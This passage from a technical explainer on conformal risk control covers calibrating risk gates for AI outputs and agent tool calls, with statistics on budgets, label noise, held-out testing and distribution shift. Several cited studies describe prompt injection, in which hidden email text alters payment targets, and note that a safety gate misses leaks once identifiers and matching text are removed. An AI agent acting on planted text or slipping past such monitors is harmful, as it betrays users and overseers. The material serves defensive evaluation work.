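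### Averages that hide rare, serious harm

A low average can also conceal a high rate of harm in one small category, as in the earlier example of requests in one language. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the tool calls of AI agents. A payment call has several fields, such as the amount and the receiving account. An agent may copy the amount from an email, but hidden text in that email should not be able to change the account. The paper assigns each field a role, such as target (where the action goes), credential, command or content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the gate lets the new value through.

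Suppose a share p of all fields have a certain role. If the violation rate over all fields is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p, which happens when all the violations fall there. In the paper's test data, about 12% of fields are target fields, so an overall limit of 1% allows violations in up to about 8% of them.

An operator who can set only an overall budget has to shrink it to α·p to guarantee a rate of α within the role. For target fields and a 1% limit, the overall budget has to be 0.12%. CRC then needs at least 833 calibration cases before any threshold can qualify, compared with 99 for a budget of 1%. A method that uses only the overall losses cannot avoid this smaller budget, because it cannot distinguish between two data sources that Rahman and colleagues construct. Both have the same scores and the same overall losses, but one has every violation in harmless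 content fields and the other has every violation in the sensitive role.

The problem appeared in the paper's tests on InjecAgent, another benchmark of attacks through planted text. The violation rate over all fields was 2.9%, within the overall budget of 10%, but the gate let through every attacked target field. The paper also tested four ways of combining the fields into one loss with a single threshold, including weighting them by risk and by rarity. Each exceeded a 1% limit on target violations on at least one of six models, and the highest rate was 21.2%.

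Rahman and colleagues instead run CRC separately for each role, giving each its own budget and threshold. On the same test, target violations stayed between 0.0% and 0.3%. With a scorer that an operator could deploy, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of episodes, compared with 6.0% under an overall budget and 39.7% with no defence. But the separate gates were more restrictive than the overall budget, blocking or altering 30.6% of harmless fields rather than 16.4%. If every flagged call was abandoned, agents completed 9.9% of their tasks rather than 27.4%.

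Very rare roles have too few examples for a useful bound of their own. Each calibration split contained between 0 and 22 credential fields, so the smallest budget CRC could meet for credentials alone averaged from 6.7% to 63.6%, depending on the model. The paper therefore pools credentials with targets and commands. No credential violations were observed, but the 1% guarantee covers the pool, and the pooled rate can hide a high violation rate among credentials, just as the rate over all fields can.

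Even after the split by role, each role's rate still averages over attacked and unattacked fields. In these benchmarks, attacked fields made up about 85% to 94% of the target fields, but attacks would be much rarer in ordinary use. If attackers reached 1% of target fields, a gate could let every attack through and still meet a 1% budget.

An operator can avoid this by bounding the share of harmful cases that get through. For the service with 10,000 requests and a budget of 1.2%, the gate sends 100 of the 200 harmful responses, so that share is 50%. To bound it, the operator runs CRC only on harmful calibration cases. In the example with 499 requests, only 30 were harmful, so the smallest possible budget would be 1/31, or about 3.2%.

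*Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) uses a denominator of this kind for medical images. It measures how often severe cases would receive a harmful action such as routine follow-up. On a set of skin images, the paper's test supported a 5% limit for severe cases as a whole and for melanoma. It did not support that limit for squamous-cell carcinoma, although the system made no errors on the 42 calibration cases. After a correction for testing many policies and groups, the upper bound was 21.6%. Even without the correction, 42 cases are too few to show a rate below 5%, because the 95% upper bound would be about 6.9%.

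### Labels that miss harm

The bound applies to harm as the labels record it. Operators often use a language model to label large numbers of responses, and some of those labels will be wrong.

Let m be the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmless, and suppose for now that it raises no false alarms. CRC keeps the labelled loss within α. The true loss also includes the harmful responses that the judge missed and the gate sent. The missed ones make up a fraction mμ of all requests, where μ is the ungated loss, so

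true expected loss ≤ α + mμ.

This is the worst case, in which the gate sends every harmful response that the judge missed. If the misses are unrelated to the risk score, the judge catches a share 1 − m of the harmful responses that the gate sends, and the limit is α/(1 − m). The limits below are for the example with a budget of 2% and about 6% harm without a gate.

| Harmful responses the judge misses | Limit if misses are unrelated to the score | Limit if the gate sends every missed one |
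|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| One third | 3% | 4% |
| One half | 4% | 5% |
| Two thirds | 6% | 6% |

In the last row, labeled harm is only 2% without any gate, so the budget gives almost no protection. The case in the right-hand column is a serious possibility when the judge and the scorer are similar models, because they are likely to rate the same responses as harmless.

Several experiments with randomly flipped labels seem more reassuring. *SCOPE* (2026) tests a method that decides when to trust a model's comparison of two answers. With up to 20% of the calibration labels flipped, the true error rate stayed below the 10% budget and fell as the noise grew. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters factual claims about images, found the same with up to 15% flipped, while the system's abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for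 Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), flipping 10% of labels cut the share of questions answered from 84.9% to 8.5%.

Random label flips are safe at any threshold where fewer than half of the responses sent are harmful, because the labels then overstate the harm and CRC becomes stricter. For example, if 200 of 10,000 responses are harmful, flipping 10% of the labels hides 20 harmful responses and makes 980 harmless ones look harmful. A judge that mostly misses harm produces labels that understate it, and these experiments did not test that case. *IntroConformal* warns that systematic labelling bias could lead to a threshold that is too permissive.

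If the operator knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the rates from a small set of human labels and converts a limit on true failures into a limit on judged failures:

judged limit = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α,

where TPR is the share of real failures that the judge flags and FPR is the share of good responses it flags by mistake. With a TPR of 80%, an FPR of 5% and a true limit of 2%, the judged limit is 6.5%. The formula assumes that the system sends every response. A gate that sends only a share c produces fewer false alarms, so the first FPR in the formula becomes c × FPR, and the judged limit changes with the threshold. The error rates also have to be right for the responses the gate sends, where harmful examples are scarce.

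Another approach is to use the judge only when it is reliable. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a judge against human labels so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts it gives is at most a chosen limit. People handle the remaining cases. This helps less with rare harm, because the limit covers all errors together. If 2% of responses are harmful, a judge that labels every response harmless misses all the harmful ones but has an error rate of only 2%.

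The G-CARB ledger has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues did not independently check it against human labels, and its search for exact marker strings can miss a leak that the agent has paraphrased. The true harm rate in the Qwen2.5 episodes could be above 13.3%, and the ledger's bound would not show it.

### Harm that nobody can observe

Some harm is missing from the labels because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) considers a rule for deciding who receives a treatment, where each outcome is good or bad. The treatment harms a person who does badly with it and would have done well without it. Each person either receives the treatment or does not, so no dataset contains both outcomes for the same person.

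Suppose 70% of treated people do well, compared with 60% of untreated people. The treatment may have helped 10% and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40% and harmed 30%. The data fit both accounts equally well.

Still, some observed outcomes rule out harm. A treated person who did well was not harmed, and a person who did badly without treatment could not have been made worse by it. Jin and Egami calibrate on observable stand-ins for harm, choosing for each person whether the treated or the untreated outcome would be more informative. In a randomised experiment, their method keeps the probability of harming the next person within α without assuming a model of the outcomes. Without random assignment, they have to estimate how treatment was assigned, and the guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples. The probability is taken over everyone, including people the rule leaves untreated,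 so, as they point out, treating people at random with probability α would satisfy the bound.

A gate's loss also leaves out any harm caused by withholding something. The loss for the language-model service is 0 whenever it refuses, even if the user needed urgent medical advice and then did something dangerous. Yu and colleagues likewise did not evaluate what happened after the gate stopped an agent and handed over the task. An operator could add a loss for harmful refusals, but would first need evidence of what users do after a refusal, which logs from a system without a gate don't contain. The combined loss could also fall as the gate became more permissive, so the standard CRC proof would no longer apply.

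## How to check on held-out data that the bound holds

Once an operator has chosen its loss and labelled its cases, it can run the finished gate on the held-out fold and compare the realised loss with the budget. The result needs careful interpretation because the bound applies to the average loss over many possible calibration folds, and the operator has only one.

### How far one threshold can stray from the budget

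In the running example, the operator has 499 calibration requests and a budget of 2%. The gate lets through the nine lowest-scoring harmful responses in the calibration fold and stops the tenth. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use the same rule for a language model that can withhold its answer to a mathematics problem. Their cut-off is the j-th lowest uncertainty score among the wrong calibration answers, where j is (n + 1)α rounded down, or 10 with the operator's numbers.

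A different sample of 499 requests would give a different tenth harmful score, which would change the threshold and its true loss, or expected loss on new requests. How much the true loss varies between samples is easy to calculate if the requests are independent draws from one distribution, no two scores tie, and the candidate thresholds are finely spaced.

Take any loss level x, say 3%, and let t be the threshold whose true loss is exactly x. The operator's threshold has a true loss above x if it is higher than t. This happens when nine or fewer harmful calibration responses score at or below t, because the tenth, which sets the threshold, then scores above t. Each calibration request has probability x of being harmful and scoring at or below t. Therefore

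P(true loss > x) = P(Bin(499, x) ≤ 9),

where Bin(499, x) is the number of successes in 499 independent trials that each succeed with probability x. The formula applies to levels below the ungated loss, since no threshold can do worse than an open gate. With an ungated loss of about 6%, that limit almost never matters here.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved the general version of this formula for conformal prediction. An equivalent statement is that the true loss follows a Beta distribution, a standard family for random quantities between 0 and 1. Angelopoulos and Bates give the coverage of a prediction set as Beta(n + 1 − j, j), which makes the miss rate Beta(j, n + 1 − j). For the gate this is Beta(10, 490), with

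mean = 10/500 = 0.02

variance = (10 × 490) / (500² × 501) ≈ 0.000039

and a standard deviation of about 0.006.

The true loss averaged over calibration folds is exactly the 2% budget, but it is above 2% in about 46% of draws, above 3% in about 7%, and above 4% in about 0.4%. Almost half of the operators who follow the procedure correctly will exceed their budget in the long run, most of them by less than one percentage point. Operators who cannot accept this need a high-probability guarantee.

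More calibration data reduces the size of the excess but not how often it occurs. With 4,999 requests, the true loss is still above 2% in about 49% of draws, but its standard deviation is only 0.2 percentage points. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculates how many calibration cases an analyst needs for a given precision. For a permitted miss rate of 5%, the analyst needs 1,270 cases for the true rate to be within one percentage point of the target with 90% probability, and 5,125 for it to be within half a point.

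### What one held-out fold can show

Suppose the held-out fold has 500 requests. The realised loss can then differ from 2% for two reasons: the threshold's true loss differs from 2%, and the 500 requests are only a sample. For a 0-or-1 loss and a held-out fold of m cases, the formula of Angelopoulos and Bates gives the combined variance as

j(n + 1 − j)(n + m + 1) / (m(n + 1)²(n + 2)).

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.0088, about 0.9 percentage points. The two sources contribute equally because m equals n + 1.

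A coin-tossing argument gives the rest of the distribution. If the harmful responses from both folds are put in one list, from lowest to highest risk score, each entry is about equally likely to come from either fold, because the folds are almost the same size. The gate lets through every entry before the tenth calibration response. At least 15 harmful held-out responses therefore get through if the first 24 entries include no more than nine from the calibration fold. This is about as likely as getting nine or fewer heads in 24 tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 15%.

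Marques proves that the number of held-out requests that end in harm exactly follows a beta-binomial distribution, assuming only that the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties. The proof also shows how the held-out results depend on one another through the shared threshold. The first held-out request ends in harm with probability 10/500. After i requests, k of which ended in harm, the probability for the next one is (10 + k)/(500 + i). It rises with k because each harmful response served makes it more likely that the threshold is too permissive.

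The next table compares a correct procedure with a faulty one that lets 14 harmful calibration responses through instead of 9 and so has an expected loss of 3%.

| Harmful responses served, out of 500 requests | Realised loss | Chance if the procedure is correct | Chance if its expected loss is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | At most 1% | 15% | 2% |
| 6 to 10 | 1.2% to 2% | 44% | 19% |
| 11 to 14 | 2.2% to 2.8% | 26% | 29% |
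| 15 or more | At least 3% | 15% | 50% |

A realised loss of 3% is a reason to investigate further, because the faulty procedure gives a loss that high about three times as often as a correct one. It does not refute the bound, since a correct procedure gives a loss that high 15% of the time.

A realised loss of 1% makes an expected loss of 3% unlikely, but it does not confirm the bound, because it is weak evidence against smaller violations. A procedure with an expected loss of 2.4% would have a realised loss of 1% or less about 7% of the time, half as often as a correct one.

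The same two results also don't show whether the true loss of the threshold in use is within the budget. With 5 harmful responses in 500 requests, the exact 95% upper limit on that loss is 2.1%, just over the budget, and with 15 the 95% lower limit is 1.9%, just under it.

Sampling error also matters when reading published results. Chen and Li set a limit of 6.5% on wrong answers submitted. They tested their method on two collections of mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter model and at most about 4,000 tokens per problem. It submitted wrong answers to 5.8% of 300 problems from Omni-MATH and 7.1% of 500 from DAPO. On 500 problems, sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, even at a fixed threshold. The excess of 0.6 points on DAPO is therefore not evidence that the method failed, and the Omni-MATH result is only weak evidence that it worked.

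### How many cases a check needs

The number of cases depends on whether the operator is testing one threshold or the procedure that chose it.

For one threshold, suppose the operator wants to tell a true loss of 2% from one of 3%. It accepts a 5% chance of raising a false alarm at 2% and wants an 80% chance of noticing a loss of 3%. The usual normal approximation gives

m = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / 0.01]² ≈ 1,400.

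The operator would raise an alert if the realised loss exceeded about 2.6%. It would need about 2,600 cases to detect a loss of 3% with 95% probability.

One held-out fold is not enough to test the procedure, however large it is. With unlimited held-out cases, the operator would know the true loss of its threshold exactly, but even a correct procedure gives a true loss above 3.1% in 5% of draws. By raising the alarm only above that level, the operator would detect the faulty procedure in the table about 40% of the time. It would detect the fault about 80% of the time if it repeated both calibration and testing on six independent pairs of folds, each with 499 calibration and 500 held-out requests, which takes about 6,000 labelled requests in total.

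If a held-out fold of m independent cases contains no harm, the 95% upper limit on the true loss is about 3/m. This comes from setting (1 − α)^m, the chance of seeing no harm if the true loss were α, equal to 5%. For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6%. An operator needs 149 cases without harm to support a limit of 2%, and 2,995 to support a limit of 0.1%.

These figures use the exact binomial limit. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) compares it with a limit based on Hoeffding's inequality, which is also valid but looser when errors are rare. With the paper's Hoeffding formula, showing at 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 2% would take 3,745 cases with no errors instead of 149, so a report should name the method it used.

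Even when a test finds no harm, the limit it supports can be loose for the responses that users receive. If the gate withheld responses to 475 of the 500 requests, the absence of harm would still support a limit of 0.6% per request. But it would support a limit of only about 11% per response sent, because users received just 25 responses.

### The repeated-split test

Few operators can collect six independent pairs of folds. A common substitute is to shuffle one collection of labelled cases many times, as follows:

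1. Fix the scorer, the labelling rule and the list of candidate thresholds. Store each case's loss at every candidate threshold.
2. Pool the calibration and held-out cases, leaving out any case that the scorer trained on.
3. Shuffle the pool and assign n cases to calibration and the other m to testing.
4. Run CRC on the calibration cases to get a new threshold.
5. Record the average loss at that threshold on the test cases, and the share of cases the gate withholds.
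6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest at least 100 repetitions, which take little time once the losses are stored.
7. Compare the mean of the recorded losses with α.

The mean loss across splits is the right quantity to test because the bound applies to the mean. Individual splits often go over budget even when the code is correct. In the running example, about 41% of them would have a realised loss above 2%. If the operator required ten independent pairs of folds to all pass, a correct procedure would fail more than 99% of the time.

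Zhou and Wang do count the splits that exceed the budget, because they study rules with a high-probability guarantee, which CRC does not give.

Checking that each chosen threshold met the budget on its own calibration fold also doesn't test the bound, because CRC chooses the threshold to meet the budget on that fold. Yu and colleagues report that all 3,200 calibrations in one of their comparisons satisfied the corrected criterion, but point out that this does not mean every held-out fold met its budget.

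To decide whether the mean is too high, the operator computes its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the recorded losses divided by the square root of the number of splits. With 1,000 splits in the running example, this is 0.0088/√1,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. A mean more than two or three standard errors above α suggests a fault.

The test can detect faults that can't be seen in a single split. For example, if the code leaves out the worst-case loss, the expected loss with 500 calibration requests rises from just under 2% to about 2.2%. On one held-out fold of 500 requests, that excess amounts to one extra harmful response, but over 1,000 splits, the mean loss is more than six standard errors above the budget.

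A mean far below α also needs an explanation. The code that Angelopoulos and Bates print for this test has a misplaced bracket, which sets the cut-off at the largest calibration score. With 500 calibration images and a target of 90%, it would produce a coverage of 500/501, or 99.8%. The guarantee would hold, but the prediction sets would be needlessly large. An analyst who checked only that coverage was at least 90% would miss the error, but could find it by expecting a figure close to 90%, as the comment in the code advises. For a gate, a low mean may instead reflect tied scores or a model that rarely causes harm.

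The test can also reveal leakage, depending on which steps the code repeats for each split. Suppose it retrains the scorer each time, and calibration cases slip into the training data. The scorer will give the harmful calibration cases high risk scores because it was trained on them. The threshold will then be too permissive, and the mean held-out loss will rise above the budget.

If the scorer stays fixed, shuffling hides this kind of leak, because the cases it trained on land in both folds. Comparing the original split with the random ones can still reveal it. If the original calibration and held-out cases were exchangeable, the original held-out loss would be equally likely to take any rank among the losses from the random splits. An original loss higher than 99% of those would be strong evidence that the two folds differ.

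### The original CRC experiments

Angelopoulos and colleagues ran the repeated-split test on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits for each. The first is the polyp task, with its loss based on missed pixels. The other three use different datasets and losses:

- MS COCO is a set of photographs containing several kinds of object, and the loss is the fraction of those kinds that the prediction leaves out.
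- On ImageNet, the system may name a broad category instead of an exact one, and the loss measures how far the answer is from the truth in a tree of categories.
- Natural Questions is a set of questions with short answers. The loss is one minus the best word overlap between a proposed answer and a correct one.

The last column of the table below is calculated from the beta-binomial formula, for comparison with a 0-or-1 loss.

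| Task | Calibration cases | Held-out cases | Budget | Mean loss | Standard deviation | Standard deviation for a 0-or-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 1,000 | 781 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 | 0.0143 |
| MS COCO | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 | 0.0106 |
| ImageNet | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 | 0.0020 |
| Natural Questions | 2,500 | 1,110 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 | 0.0165 |

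All four means are within budget, by between 0.0001 and 0.0013, but many individual splits exceeded it. If the polyp results were spread evenly around their mean, about 45% of the polyp splits had a loss above 10%.

The spreads are smaller than for a 0-or-1 loss because partial losses vary less from case to case. For any bounded loss, a good approximation to the standard deviation is

s × √(1/n + 1/m),

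where s is the standard deviation of the loss across cases at the chosen threshold. An operator can use it to plan a test, or to check that the spread of its own results is plausible.

These experiments are good evidence that the procedure works as the theorem predicts for several kinds of loss. But their budgets are all between 5% and 30%. At 5% with 30,000 calibration cases, the worst-case loss added as a correction takes up one of 1,500 allowed losses, so an error in the correction would barely affect the results. In the running example, it takes up one of ten.

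### What random splits cannot test

Because shuffling guarantees exchangeability only within the collection, the test cannot show whether next month's requests will resemble the ones in it.

This limitation is almost total for a 0-or-1 loss, because the coin-tossing argument used only the order of the scores and the sizes of the folds. With no ties and enough harmful responses, the operator would get the same distribution of held-out losses from this year's requests, last year's, or invented ones, which is why Marques calls the distribution universal. The operator can therefore use a matching histogram as evidence that the code is correct, but not to learn anything about the traffic.

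The test also does not detect near-copies. If the collection contains many lightly edited versions of the same request, shuffling spreads them over both folds and the mean stays within budget, but the results are less informative about new kinds of requests. Feng and colleagues split by whole tasks, which keeps such copies in one fold.

Splitting the data by date, user or source tests the assumption. The operator calibrates on earlier requests and tests on later ones, or holds out all the requests from some users or one source. A split by date can show that the scorer has become worse at recognising a new style of harmful request, a change that a random split hides by mixing old and new requests in both folds.

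The random split is still useful as a control. *When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a method for forecasting the capacity of a satellite link. The reproduction was more accurate than the published version, but 39.1% of its forecasts were too high, above the budget of 35%. To find out why, the researchers changed only the split. The method met its budget in all three tests with a random split and in none with a split by time, which ruled out a coding error as the cause.

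Even when the average stays within its limit, comparing random splits with splits by time can reveal problems for individual agents. *Conformal Risk Sharing* (2026) set a target of 90% coverage for each of many agents on a set of weather records. With random splits, mean coverage was about 96%, and about 5% of agents were below the target. With splits by time, mean coverage was as low as 93.1%, still above the target, but up to 25% of agents were below it.

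An operator can split the data by date and rank the held-out loss among the losses from random splits of the same sizes, as described above for leakage. A single date split has as much sampling noise as a random one, so this comparison can miss a small change. With a year of data, the operator could calibrate on each month, test on the next, and look for a trend in the eleven results. Passing these tests shows that past changes did not break the bound, but the next change may be of a different kind.

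Splits by user or source also reduce the effective sample size, because cases from one group tend to resemble each other. Suppose 500 held-out requests come from 50 users with ten requests each, and the correlation between the losses of two requests from the same user is 0.2. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8, so the fold gives about as much information about the average loss as 180 independent requests.

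Results also need to be reported separately for each group, because an average can hide differences between them. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images by holding out three of seven image generators at a time. At a budget of 20%, their exact binomial rule never went over budget when the test set contained at most one of the three hardest generators, and always did when it contained all three.

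Repeated splits of one collection reuse the same data, so they are not equivalent to independent datasets. Any two of the calibration folds that Yu and colleagues drew from their 984 runs share 246 runs on average. The paper describes the range of results over 200 splits as a measure of how much the results depend on which runs go into which fold, and warns that the percentiles of that range are not confidence intervals. More splits give a more precise average for the same 984 runs but add no information about runs outside the collection. The relevant evidence for the threshold an operator deploys is still its loss on the original held-out fold.

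### What to report

Zhou and Wang recommend that authors state the type of bound, the value of δ and the way they split the data, include a random split as a control, and release their scores. For a gate calibrated with CRC, a useful report of a held-out check would contain:

- the loss, its maximum, its denominator, the source of the labels and the budget, and whether the operator fixed them before opening the calibration fold;
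- the kind of guarantee: a bound on expected loss, or a high-probability bound with its δ;
- the number of cases and of harmful cases in each fold, and the rule that assigned cases to folds;
- the result for the deployed threshold on the original held-out fold, as counts with an exact confidence interval, next to the ungated loss and the share of cases withheld;
- the number of random splits, the mean and standard deviation of their losses, and the values that theory predicts;
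- the results of splits by date, user or source, separately for each group;
- the scores and labels, so that others can repeat the calculation.

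## What makes the guarantee fail

The proof of the CRC bound assumes that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, that the operator fixed the scorer and the candidate thresholds in advance, that the loss never falls as the gate becomes more permissive, and that some setting is cautious enough to meet the budget. Each of these conditions can fail in ordinary use. Most of the failures can be repaired, but the repairs require more labelled data, a stricter gate or further assumptions.

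### Changed traffic

Researchers often measure a change in traffic by total variation distance, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old distribution and its probability under the new one. The distance is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. If 1% of the new requests are of a kind that never occurred before, and the other 99% have the same distribution as the old ones, the distance is 0.01.

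For independent cases, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that

E[L(τ̂)] ≤ α + B × (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ),

where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. The extra term adds up n distances, so it becomes useless very quickly. In the running example, with 499 calibration requests and a budget of 2%, a distance of 0.1% adds 50 percentage points. At 0.2% the bound exceeds 100%, which is no bound at all. Collecting more calibration data makes it worse.

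Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, replace the sum with a weighted average. If the smallest possible loss is 0, their bound is

E[L(τ̂)] ≤ α + B × (w̃₁D₁ + w̃₂D₂ + … + w̃ₙDₙ).

Here Dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the whole sequence of cases and its distribution after swapping case i with the new case. The operator chooses the weights w̃ᵢ, which add up to less than 1. If the cases are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ, so if every calibration case is at distance d from the new one, the extra term is less than 2Bd.

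A direct argument gives a slightly better bound when the calibration cases all come from one distribution and the new case comes independently from another. The new case does not affect τ̂, and at any fixed threshold the expected losses under the two distributions differ by at most Bd, so the expected loss is at most α + Bd. The sum in the CRC paper is so large because its proof alters all n calibration cases to match the new case, although altering only the new case would be enough.

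| Distance d | Sum of distances, 499 cases | Weighted average, equal weights | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.0% | 2.02% | 2.01% |
| 0.1% | 51.9% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 1% | No bound | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | No bound | 22.0% | 12.0% |

The limits in the last column are realistic. If 1% of new requests belong to an unfamiliar kind of attack, and the scorer scores all of those responses as low risk, the expected loss rises from 2% to almost 3%.

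Operators can rarely calculate any of these limits because they don't know the distance d. It depends on the labels as well as the requests, so a sample of unlabelled new requests isn't enough to determine it fully.

### Giving recent cases more weight

The weights in the bound of Farinhas and colleagues also change how the operator picks the threshold. The operator gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed without looking at the data, and keeps the most permissive threshold at which

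(B + w₁L₁(τ) + … + wₙLₙ(τ)) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ α.

If traffic drifts steadily, older cases are less like the new one and should count for less. The paper suggests shrinking the weights by a constant factor with each case further back, such as 0.99 for the latest case, 0.99² for the one before, and so on.

Farinhas and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 2,000 time points. Each case had up to ten correct labels. The loss was the share of them the prediction left out, and the budget was 20%. At each step, both methods recalibrated using the labels available so far. The table gives the average loss over ten trials.

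| Data | Plain CRC | Recent cases weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two abrupt changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

The weighted rule stayed within 20%, although the theorem's bound is 20% plus an unknown amount. Labels arrived immediately in this test, whereas an operator who waits a month for them has no recent labelled cases to favour.

The weights also reduce the effective size of the calibration fold. Weights of 0.99, 0.99² and so on never add up to more than 99, however many cases there are, so the added worst-case loss always uses at least one percentage point of the budget. No amount of data would therefore allow a budget below 1%. One percentage point is a small part of a 20% budget but half of a 2% one. In the running example, the harmful responses that pass could have a total weight of only about 1, whereas plain CRC lets nine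 through.

### Weighting by likelihood ratios

If the operator knows how the mix of requests has changed, it can correct for the change exactly. Let w(x) be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as common request x is in the new traffic as in the old. For a new request x, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the most permissive threshold at which

(w(x)B + w(X₁)L₁(τ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(τ)) / (w(x) + w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ)) ≤ α,

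where Xᵢ is calibration request i. They prove that the expected loss on the new traffic is then at most α, provided that only the mix of requests has changed. A given request must be as likely to end in harm as before, and the new traffic can't contain requests that were impossible in the old.

Suppose 50 of the 499 calibration requests were in one language, and that language now makes up half of the traffic instead of a tenth. Each of those 50 requests gets a weight of 5, and each of the others gets 5/9. For a new request in that language, the harmful calibration responses that pass the gate can have a total weight of at most about 5.1, which allows one in that language or nine in the others. For a new request in another language, the limit is about 9.4, so the gate can be more permissive. If all new traffic were in the first language, only its 50 calibration requests would count, and the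 gate could let none of their harmful responses through.

Operators usually have to estimate the ratio, for example with a classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that at a fixed threshold the resulting error in the loss can be as large as B times the average error in the ratio. With an average error of 0.1, the true loss could therefore be ten percentage points higher than estimated. A budget of 2% would require a very accurate estimate of the ratio.

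### Evidence that disappears

The bound can fail even when the users, their requests and the rate of harm stay the same, if a change removes the information that the scorer relies on. Yu and colleagues tested this with 80 pairs of constructed agent episodes. In one episode of each pair, the agent reads a private record, summarises it and sends the summary outside the organisation. In the other, it does the same with a public record. The scorer can link the outgoing message to the private record through identifiers that the tools pass along or through matching text.

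Yu and colleagues calibrated the gate on episodes with the identifiers present and the text rewritten so that it no longer matched. They then froze the threshold and changed the evidence.

| Identifiers | Matching text | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Removed (as in calibration) | 0% |
| Present | Present | 0% |
| Removed | Present | 0% |
| Removed | Removed | 50% |

Half of the episodes were leaks, so the loss without the gate is 50%. With both links gone, the gate stopped none of the leaks. In practice, a software update that stops passing identifiers between tools could have this effect, and the operator might notice only that the gate was interrupting less often.

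Recalibrating can restore the bound but may leave the gate useless. In another constructed set of episodes, Yu and colleagues removed 20% of the links between records and recalibrated with a budget of 10%. The gate then let no harm through, but it stopped every episode, compared with 39% when the links were intact.

Retrieval systems and tools can also become less reliable. In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied agents that look up documents, call tools and then write an answer. The loss is 1 if the gate accepts a run in which any step failed, and the budget is 8%. In one test on SQuAD, a public set of questions with supporting passages, they made retrieval harder after calibration by adding irrelevant passages.

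| Gate | Loss after the change | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| CRC with a score for the final answer | 31.7% | 45.1% |
| Confidence cut-off without CRC | 17.6% | 62.7% |
| CRC with a score for retrieval | 0.1% | 74.4% |
| CRC with a score for the whole run | About 0% | 68.4% |
| The same, adjusted for drift | About 0% | 68.6% |

The final-answer score clearly failed, though drift may not be the only cause. A run can fail at an early step and still end in a plausible answer, and Opoku and Banahene prove that limiting visible errors in the answer does not limit such failures, even without drift. The two whole-run gates were so far below the budget, and stopped so many runs, that this test can't show whether the drift adjustment helps. The adjustment made more difference in one of Opoku and Banahene's simulations, where it cut the loss after the change from 6.6% to 1.9%.

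The adjustment gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble current ones. Its guarantee requires a safety margin of √(ln(m/δ) / 2n′), where m is the number of candidate thresholds and n′ is the effective sample size, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ². With 100 candidates and δ = 10%, this margin uses up an entire 8% budget unless n′ is above 540. For a 2% budget, n′ would have to be above 8,600. The bound also adds a term for the remaining difference between current and past runs. When Opoku and Banahene estimated the two terms together on their benchmark, their combined median after the change was 67.5 percentage points, while the measured loss was 0.3%. They recommend treating the figure as a warning sign, and it is too large to be useful as a guarantee.

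### Steps, sessions and users

The guarantee can fail if an operator with few sessions but many steps in each counts every step as a calibration case. Steps in one session share a user, a task and often the same mistake, so they are more like each other than like steps from a new session. The steps are therefore not exchangeable.

Suppose the calibration fold has 25 sessions of 20 steps each, and every step in a session has the same score and label. If the operator counts each step as a case, there are 500 cases, and a 2% budget allows 9 harmful steps to pass. Each harmful session contains 20 harmful steps, so the gate has to stop every harmful session, and the threshold ends up just below the lowest harmful score. A new harmful session then passes only if it scores lower than every harmful session in the calibration fold. As long as at least one of the 26 sessions, including the new one,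 is harmful and no two have the same score, the chance that the new session is harmful and passes is 1/26. The expected loss is therefore 3.8%, nearly twice the budget.

If the operator had counted each session as one case, conformal risk control (CRC) would correctly have found no threshold, because 25 cases are too few to guarantee an expected loss below 1/26.

The fix is to treat each whole session as one calibration case, as Yu and colleagues do with episodes and Opoku and Banahene do with runs. If the same people return for many sessions, their sessions are not exchangeable with a new user's either, so each user should be one case.

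Using larger units, such as users instead of requests, leaves fewer cases and changes what the bound covers. If each user's average loss is one case, someone who sends a thousand requests counts as much as someone who sends ten. The guarantee then applies to the loss averaged over users, and the share of harmful responses across all requests could be higher if heavy users get harmful responses more often.

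### A calibration fold used twice

*When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?* (Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi, 2026) measures what happens when the calibration fold is also used to build the candidates. It studies power grids, where operators plan how much each power station should generate so that no line overloads, even if another line fails. The full problem can have millions of constraints, but only a few affect the answer, so a common shortcut is to enforce a short fixed list.

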